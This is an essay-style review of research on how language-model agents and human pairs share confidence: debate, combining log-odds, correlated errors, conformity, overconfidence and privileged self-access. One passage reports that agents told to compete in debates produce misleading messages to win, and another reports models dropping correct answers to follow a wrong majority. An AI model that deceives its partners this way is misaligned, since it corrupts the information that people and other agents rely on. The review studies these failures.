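Voting can't settle a disagreement between two agents, but they can still work out how far to trust their joint answer. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) studied this with 30 pairs of open models on five benchmarks. Each agent answered, read the other's reasoning and answered again. It kept its first answer unless the debate had raised its confidence by more than a set amount. The system then combined the two agents' log-odds, adding them if the answers agreed and following the more confident agent if they didn't.

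The researchers compared accuracy with that of the better single model, using a score that accounts for how common each answer category is. The table shows the average change in percentage points. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions. The task in VAST and EZStance is to identify an author's position, and in HatEval it is to decide whether a text is hate speech.

| | BoolQ | VAST | EZStance | HatEval | MMLU |
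|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate on every question | −4.8 | −6.0 | −8.2 | −3.3 | +4.4 |
| Debate only after a disagreement | −0.2 | −2.2 | −0.6 | +4.8 | +3.1 |
| Debate with combined stated confidence | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.9 | +3.4 | +3.4 |

Combining confidence mainly prevented the losses that debate on every question caused. It didn't make the pairs consistently more accurate than their better member.

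Combined confidence was a much better guide to which joint answers to trust. Elahi and colleagues ranked answers by confidence and measured the accuracy of the rest as they discarded the least confident ones. On this measure, combined confidence beat the better single model in all 30 pairs when it came from token probabilities, and in 26 when the models stated their confidence. This ranking is useful if a person can check the doubtful answers.

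The debate seems to have contributed little to this success. In Elahi and colleagues' comparison, its median advantage over combining the first answers without debate was only 0.08 percentage points with token probabilities and 0.45 with stated confidence. They nevertheless describe the version without debate as substantially less effective. As with Koriat's virtual pairs, most of the benefit came from comparing separate answers and their confidence.

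### Copies make the same mistakes

Adding log-odds is correct only if the agents' errors are independent. Elahi and colleagues therefore multiplied the combined log-odds by a factor estimated from questions with known answers. The factor was below 1 in 118 of 120 cases, with a median of 0.65. Two agents that agree with 80% confidence each would together be 94% confident if their evidence were independent, but only 86% confident with the median factor. The agents had read each other's reasoning, which is one source of overlap in their evidence. The factor also corrects any other overconfidence in the combined score, so it doesn't measure shared errors alone.

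Copies of one model tend to get the same questions wrong. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, five answers from Qwen to the same question included only 1.45 distinct answers on average. Qwen was right about 75% of the time, so if its errors had been independent, at least one of the five answers would have been right on 99.9% of questions, but the actual figure was 79%. Even a perfect method of choosing among the five would have gained only about 4 percentage points over a single answer, which helps explain why confidence had such small effects in these groups.

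Choosing varied starting answers from ten candidates raised the share of questions with at least one right answer to 91%, but after confidence training this improved the final accuracy of Qwen's debates by only half a percentage point. The agents rarely recognized the right answers it added. Making the sampling more random didn't help either. Qwen mostly gave the same answer in a different style or language.

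People gain more easily from a partner of similar ability. Copies of a model have identical ability but gain little, because they share the same blind spots. Different models of similar ability may be more like the human pairs who did well, but Lin and Hooi's results don't show a clear pattern. The only pair that did worse than its better member had a 13-point gap in accuracy, but another pair with a 13-point gap gained more than 5 points.

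The models in all three studies were far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A newer model with more accurate confidence might be a more useful partner, but its errors might be concentrated on questions that other leading models also get wrong.

### Following a wrong majority

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested whether models give in to a group, as people did in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. A model answered last, after six other agents had all given the same wrong answer to a reasoning question. On average, five large models abandoned 23.5% of the answers they had got right alone. The rate was 24.4% for GPT-4o, 10.0% for Llama-3.1-405B, and 95.3% for the much smaller Qwen2-7B.

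Changing an answer in this situation isn't necessarily conformity, since agreement among six agents would be strong evidence if they had reached their answers independently. A more informative test is whether the model changes its answer more readily when it is wrong than when it is right.

| | Adopted the right answer after an error, when all six peers were right | Abandoned a right answer, when all six peers were wrong |
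|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 98.7% | 95.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 56.1% | 28.9% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 29.0% | 10.0% |

Qwen2-7B followed the group almost regardless of the evidence. The two larger models distinguished good advice from bad to some extent, although Llama also ignored most of the right answers, which partly explains why it resisted wrong ones.

The group's record also affected the models' answers. When the peers had been right in five earlier rounds and then gave a wrong answer, the five large models abandoned 31.3% of their right answers. When the peers had been wrong in the earlier rounds and then gave the right answer, the models abandoned 47.2% of their right answers. Apparently they often rejected an answer they would have given themselves because an unreliable group had given it. Human partners tend towards the opposite mistake, equality bias, in which they give too little weight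 to differences in reliability.

### Confidence that rises when someone disagrees

Prasad and Nguyen had ten models argue for and against policy proposals in 60 debates. Each side made three speeches and privately rated its chance of winning after each one. Only one side can win, so the two ratings should average 50%. They averaged 72.9% after the first speech and 83.3% after the last. In 61.7% of debates, both sides finished at 75% or more.

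A difference in skill can't explain this, because the same thing happened when models debated copies of themselves. Even when the researchers told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average rating rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Bluffing can't explain it either, since the ratings were about the same whether or not the opponent could see them. Student debaters in an earlier study gave themselves a 65% chance of winning on average, so people are overconfident in this setting too.

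A model's belief that it is winning an argument may not reflect its confidence in a factual answer. *CRAwDAD* (2025) comes closer to measuring that confidence, because two models debated questions about cause and effect that had right answers. A model usually became more confident when its opponent persuaded it to switch, and it didn't become less confident when it defended its original answer. Greater confidence after agreement can be reasonable, but disagreement is also evidence, and it lowered the bets of the human pairs studied by Pescetelli and colleagues. Still, in 577 cases, debate corrected a wrong answer that the first model to speak had initially given with over 90% confidence.

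The rise in confidence would be harmless if it were larger for right answers, but *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) suggests that this is mostly not the case when similar agents debate. Their second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with their first-round confidence, but at only 0.10 with whether they were right. Answers with 60–70% confidence were right 62.9% of the time, while those with at least 90% confidence were right only about 58% of the time. The debate helped a little, since the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 53.5% to 60.6%.

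The instructions given to agents can make their debates worse. According to *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, agents that compete produce misleading messages to win, so their messages are not reliable information. Agents that seek consensus drop informative disagreements. Neither kind of agent benefits when the joint answer is right, which is the incentive that makes human confidence reports useful.

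### Confidence during a long task

Most of these experiments involve single questions, but agents increasingly work on tasks with many steps. Lin and colleagues point out that accurate confidence at each step isn't enough to determine how likely the whole task is to succeed. Suppose all ten steps of a task must go right, and an agent is accurately 95% confident at each. If errors are independent, the task succeeds 60% of the time. If all the errors fall in the same few attempts, it succeeds 95% of the time, and if no attempt ever contains more than one error, only 50%.

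In tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Averaging over all the steps also hid overconfidence late in the task. An agent that hands over a half-finished job and reports 90% confidence may therefore give its partner less information than a step count would.

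## Does coordination need self-knowledge, or only accurate estimates from any source?

Counting an agent's steps requires no self-knowledge, yet the count can be as informative as the agent's own confidence report. This points to a general objection to the idea that coordination depends on metacognition. A group that weighs votes by their log-odds needs only the probability that each answer is right, and that probability can come from any source. Omar's vote gets a weight of 1.39 whether he says he is 80% sure or a stranger who has studied his record gives his answer an 80% chance. An external estimate, meaning a prediction of Omar's accuracy that doesn't come from his self-monitoring, would serve the group just as well if it were equally accurate on each answer.

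Sometimes such an estimate is easy to get. Suppose Ruth correctly answers 90% of questions on ships and 60% of questions on birds, Omar does the reverse, and half of the questions are on each topic. Both are right 75% of the time overall. A friend who knows how accurate they are on each topic can tell them whom to follow on each question, and they will be right 90% of the time, even if neither can judge their own accuracy.

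In the lighthouse example, the friend is much less useful. The flash is always equally strong, and Ruth and Omar are each right 84% of the time. Someone who knows only their records can only give every answer an 84% chance of being right. These estimates are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help settle a disagreement, so the pair tosses a coin and stays at 84%. If Ruth and Omar report how strong their evidence was, which nobody else knows, they will be right 92% of the time.

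The main reply to the objection is that an agent may have privileged access, meaning information about its own states that an outside observer with the same public evidence lacks. Self-reports may also be easier to obtain. Omar can tell a stranger how sure he is about a single flash, whereas the friend needs a record of Omar's answers and some reason to think it applies to the new task.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) define introspection in an AI system as getting information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. They give the example of someone who wakes up, reads a thermometer that an experimenter used on her while she slept, and correctly reports a fever. Her report is about her own body, but anyone could have read the thermometer.

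Outsiders may also have information that the agent lacks. Lin and colleagues point out that some of an agent's uncertainty comes from unreliable tools and changing surroundings, which it can't estimate by examining itself. The value of self-reports therefore depends on how much private information the agent has and how much of it the reports convey.

### Can an observer judge your confidence as well as you can?

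Vuillaume, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing self- and hetero-metacognition in the absence of verbal communication*, compared people's judgments of their own confidence with an observer's guesses about it. They analysed data from 48 women, who worked in pairs. One woman heard two short tones, pressed a key to show which was higher, and rated her confidence from 1 to 4. Her partner could see which key she pressed, but not the rating, and guessed how confident she was. The partners also swapped roles. In a final condition, each woman watched a silent video of herself doing the task and guessed her own earlier confidence.

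The table shows metacognitive sensitivity, for which 50% is no better than chance.

| Who gave the rating | What she had to go on | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| The performer | The tones and her own experience of choosing | 60% |
| Her partner | The tones and the performer's behaviour | 59% |
| Her partner | The performer's behaviour only | 53% |
| The performer, later | A silent video of herself | 53% |

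Partners who heard the tones did as well as the performers, and the data were about six times as likely if there was no true difference between them as if there was one. Vuillaume and colleagues conclude that, at least in this task, performers have no privileged access.

This conclusion goes too far, because a partner who hears the tones has evidence of her own. In the lighthouse example, Omar's confidence in a right answer is higher than his confidence in a wrong one 80% of the time. If Ruth sees equally well and judges his answers by what she saw, the figure for her confidence in his answers is 92%. Omar can't separate the light from the noise in his own perception, but Ruth's perception contains different noise, so she can often tell when he is wrong. Omar still has private information about how strong his evidence was, and the pair would do best using both estimates. A partner can therefore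 match the performer's sensitivity even if the performer has privileged access.

The silent condition has the opposite problem. The partner's sensitivity fell to 53%, less than a third as far above chance as the performer's. But the performer had heard how far apart the tones were, which is public information about the trial's difficulty. A cleaner test would be to tell the partner how far apart the tones were without playing them.

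The silent condition shows that behaviour alone reveals something about accuracy. The speed of the performer's answer accounted for about half of the link between her confidence and her partner's guess. People can also use the speed of a movement once it has begun. In *Inferring subjective states through the observation of actions*, observers watched videos of people picking up an object to show their decision. The videos were edited so that every actor started moving after the same delay. Observers still judged faster movements to be more confident, and their guesses correlated with the actors' own confidence ratings. *Linking differences in action perception with differences in action execution* confirmed sensitivity to movement speed in a group of 69 people, some of whom had movement disorders.

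Observers can therefore get some of the information in a confidence report without asking for it. But in the tone experiment, behaviour alone was a poor substitute for the performer's own rating.

### Votes weighted by brain signals

A machine can measure a person's behaviour more precisely than an observer can, and can also measure brain activity. In *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface*, ten people saw each picture of penguins for a quarter of a second and decided whether it included a polar bear, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. For each person, a program learned from 288 trials which brain signals and response times tended to go with correct answers. It then estimated the chance that each new answer was right, and the researchers used this estimate to weight the person's vote. They had earlier tried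 the approach with simple shapes in *Collaborative Brain-Computer Interface for Aiding Decision-Making*, also with ten participants.

When the researchers combined the ten people's answers into groups, the program's weights did better than stated confidence in groups of two, four, six and eight. The two methods did equally well in groups of three and nine, and stated confidence did better in groups of five and seven. An external estimate was therefore at least a reasonable replacement for stated confidence.

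The comparison somewhat favored the program, which had learned from each person's record, whereas stated confidence went into the vote as a raw percentage. The researchers tried several ways of rescaling the percentages, but none made a significant difference. All the groups also came from the same ten people, so the results for different group sizes are not independent.

Stated confidence was a much worse guide to accuracy when people worked in pairs and saw each other's answers and confidence after every trial. It no longer differed significantly between right and wrong first answers (p = 0.052), while the program's estimate still did. Participants gave these ratings before seeing their partner's, but they knew the partner would see them, so they may have adjusted their reports to each other, as in confidence matching. However, there were only seven pairs, and their first answers were wrong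 34% of the time, compared with 23% for people who had worked alone, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If the result holds up, it suggests that external estimates have an advantage when people have reasons to exaggerate, because it is easier to say "I'm certain" than to produce the brain signals of someone who is right.

Reports of confidence can still add information. In *Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making* (Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues, 2021), two sets of ten people watched simulated military scenes and decided whether a figure was wearing a helmet or a cap. Groups of two to eight did better when the program used stated confidence as well as brain signals and response times, so the reports evidently contained information that the other two measures lacked. In the first scene, adding brain signals to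 reports and response times also improved performance in groups of all these sizes.

But asking for reports takes time, and participants had up to two seconds to give them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore built a system that makes a decision as soon as the fastest member answers and updates it as more answers and confidence ratings arrive.

These experiments show that a group can benefit from private information even when people don't report it. But the program based its estimate partly on the person's own brain activity, so the experiments don't show that a group can do without private information.

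### Do models predict their own answers better than other models do?

With language models, researchers can compare self-prediction and outside prediction more directly, by giving two models the same record of one model's behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions about what it would do, such as what the second character of its response to a given prompt would be. They trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o did so only 31.8% of the time. When they reversed the roles, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time.

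More data would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. GPT-4o's predictions of itself also kept up with changes in its behaviour. After further training altered its answers, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, although its training had included no questions about how its behaviour had changed.

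This is good evidence that models have privileged access to simple facts about their own output, but these facts are of little use to a partner. The models couldn't predict features of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure. The training also didn't clearly improve a model's ability to coordinate with copies of itself.

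The successes also don't require the model to represent its own thinking, because it could work out its answer internally and then pick out the second character. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes this objection and distinguishes privileged access from second-order computation, which uses a representation of another computation. Judging whether an answer is right is a different problem, because correctness depends on the world as well as on the model.

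In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained two models of similar size, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU exam questions. Seeing only the question, Llama was right about its own success 77.6% of the time, and Qwen was right about Llama's 78.2% of the time. Qwen did no better than Llama at predicting Qwen's success. When they could also see the answers, Qwen was better at judging both models, probably because it knew more of the correct answers itself.

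Since self-prediction had no advantage, Xiao and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. The table compares the metacognitive sensitivity of this general predictor with that of each model's own confidence, which the researchers measured as the probability that the model would reply "yes" when asked whether its answer was right.

| Model that answered the questions | Its own confidence | General predictor |
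|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 58.4% | 84.9% |
| Phi-3-mini, not in the training records | 64.3% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, not in the training records | 86.1% | 87.7% |

For the first two models, an outside estimate would be far more useful to a partner than the model's own. But the predictor was specially trained to judge the models' answers, and the models were not. For Qwen3-32B, a more recent model trained to reason, the difference was less than 2 percentage points. As models get better at reporting confidence, outside estimates may add less.

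The reply to the objection is that self-reports have an advantage on new tasks, where the general predictor did have some trouble. When it moved from exam questions to trivia, it still separated right answers from wrong ones as well as a predictor trained on trivia did, but its estimates were off by an average of 10.5 percentage points instead of 2.3. Adjusting them with 5% of the trivia data, roughly 700 answers already marked right or wrong, reduced the error to 3.1 points. Asking an untrained model whether the answer was right requires no such record, but its error was 15.5 points, larger than the general predictor's even before adjustment.

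### Private information about facts, but not about mathematics

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Masked by Consensus* that tests like these hide some privileged access, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. A model that can tell which questions it will get right can therefore predict another model's success fairly well without knowing anything specific about that model.

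Researchers recorded the internal activity of three models as each read a question, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from this activity whether a given model would answer correctly. On the full sets of questions, a model's own activity usually predicted its success no better than another model's activity did. The researchers then looked only at questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. On factual questions, a model's own activity had a consistent advantage, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside prediction and a perfect one. On mathematical problems, it had no advantage.

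Anyone who is good at arithmetic can see that a sum is hard and that Omar may get it wrong. But whether he remembers the capital of Australia depends on his own history, so someone else may not be able to tell.

Questions that only one model gets right matter most to a pair, because when both are right or both are wrong, it makes no difference which one the pair follows. A small amount of private information could therefore be more useful than the results for complete sets suggest. But the test may exaggerate the advantage of private information. The probe of the outside model's activity was trained on questions where the two models usually succeed or fail together, so it may take signs that the outside model will succeed as signs that the other model will too. When only one model is right, those signs mean that the other model will fail. A neutral third model would not have this handicap.

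The private information was in the models' internal activity, and nobody asked the models to report it. Similarly, in the polar-bear experiment, a machine could use the person's brain signals whether or not the person could use them too.

Other tests have looked for privileged access in what models report. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) asked 21 open models which of two sentences was more grammatical, then compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. If a model had privileged access to its own probabilities, its replies should have matched them better than they matched those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random start. The replies didn't match the model's own probabilities any better. The models' apparent advantage in predicting themselves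 came from similarity, and any near-copy would have the same advantage.

Song, Lederman and colleagues also tested four models from OpenAI and Google on a simpler internal fact, their temperature, and found that they were no better at judging their own than another model's. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Each model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one.

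Researchers can also change a model's internal activity and check whether it detects the change. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Jack Lindsey's use of this method, called concept injection. While the model processed an unrelated request, he added a pattern of activity associated with a concept, such as writing in capital letters. Because the experimenter adds the pattern, the test can show that an internal state caused a report. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) argues that researchers need such evidence because accurate self-reports alone often can't establish introspection. But a model that detects an unusual pattern may still miss its own wrong answers, so success on this test wouldn't show that its confidence is useful to a partner.

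The overview concludes that the evidence for privileged access in models is mixed. It is unclear how much depends on training models to report on themselves. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) leaves open whether models have privileged access without such training, and suggests testing this by training a separate model to predict the first model's responses.

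### When a person works with a machine

A person working with an AI system can use an external estimate, just as a group of models can. Suppose the system answers half of all questions with 95% accuracy and the other half with 65% accuracy, and the person is right 75% of the time on both halves. If the person knows which half a question belongs to, the team can use the system's answers on the first half and the person's on the second, and be right 85% of the time, compared with 80% for the system alone. The system could report these accuracy figures itself, or a separate program could calculate them from its record.

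The person has to receive this information. If the machine writes every answer in the same assured tone and nobody supplies the figures, the person can do no better than always follow the machine, which brings the team back down to 80%. The machine's wording may still contain some clues. Xiao and colleagues' predictors did better when given a model's full response than when given only the letter it had chosen. But these predictors, unlike an ordinary reader, had trained on thousands of marked responses, so it may be safer to display a calculated figure beside the answer.

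Even accurate estimates won't help if both partners find the same questions hard. Suppose the person is right on 90% of the questions the machine finds easy and 60% of those it finds hard, for an average of 75%. The machine is still the better choice every time, so the team can't do better than the machine's own 80%.

### Calibrated output, privileged access and awareness

Three things are easy to confuse here, because people often have all of them at once when they say "I'm fairly sure".

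Calibrated confidence estimates can come from the agent, an observer or a program, but calibration isn't enough for coordination. A friend who is right 84% of the time and gives every answer an 84% chance is calibrated, but those estimates don't help a group tell which of the friend's answers are more likely to be right.

Privileged access gives an agent information that outsiders lack, but it doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence reports. Someone who can tell her strong answers from her weak ones may still overstate her confidence in both.

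For the supra-personal control hypothesis, **awareness** means that the agent can use the information in speech, reasoning and memory. This definition leaves open whether an AI system has experiences. An agent can have privileged access to information without being aware of it, like the typists who slowed down after errors they didn't realize they had made.

The benefits of sharing confidence have different requirements.

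| Benefit | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Choosing between answers on a familiar task | An estimate from any source that separates right answers from wrong ones |
| Choosing between answers on a new task or with a stranger | An estimate that doesn't need a long record, such as a report or a partner's hesitation |
| Catching errors that depend on one agent's memory or perception | Private information, which the agent can report or a machine can read |
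| Explaining a doubt, withdrawing a claim or teaching someone what a feeling of difficulty means | Awareness, so that the agent can use the information in conversation |

Choosing between two answers is the most thoroughly tested benefit of sharing confidence, and it requires the least, since accurate estimates from any source are enough. Bahrami and colleagues' pairs gained from talking about their confidence, but the gain didn't depend on awareness, because a device that displayed equally good estimates could also have helped them choose. Making signals reportable, one of three kinds of metacognitive work that Shea and colleagues describe, is one way to deliver such estimates. The other two, interpreting signals and inferring confidence from weak cues, may matter more when partners have to explain themselves or adapt to a new problem.

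None of this refutes the claim that explicit metacognition evolved for coordination, because natural selection could only favour it over the alternatives that existed at the time. A rabbit hunter had no electrodes or file of 10,000 marked answers, but he could remember how often his partner had been right, watch how quickly his partner moved, or ask his partner how sure he was. Asking would have been most useful when the hunt was unfamiliar and the partner had seen something the hunter had not.
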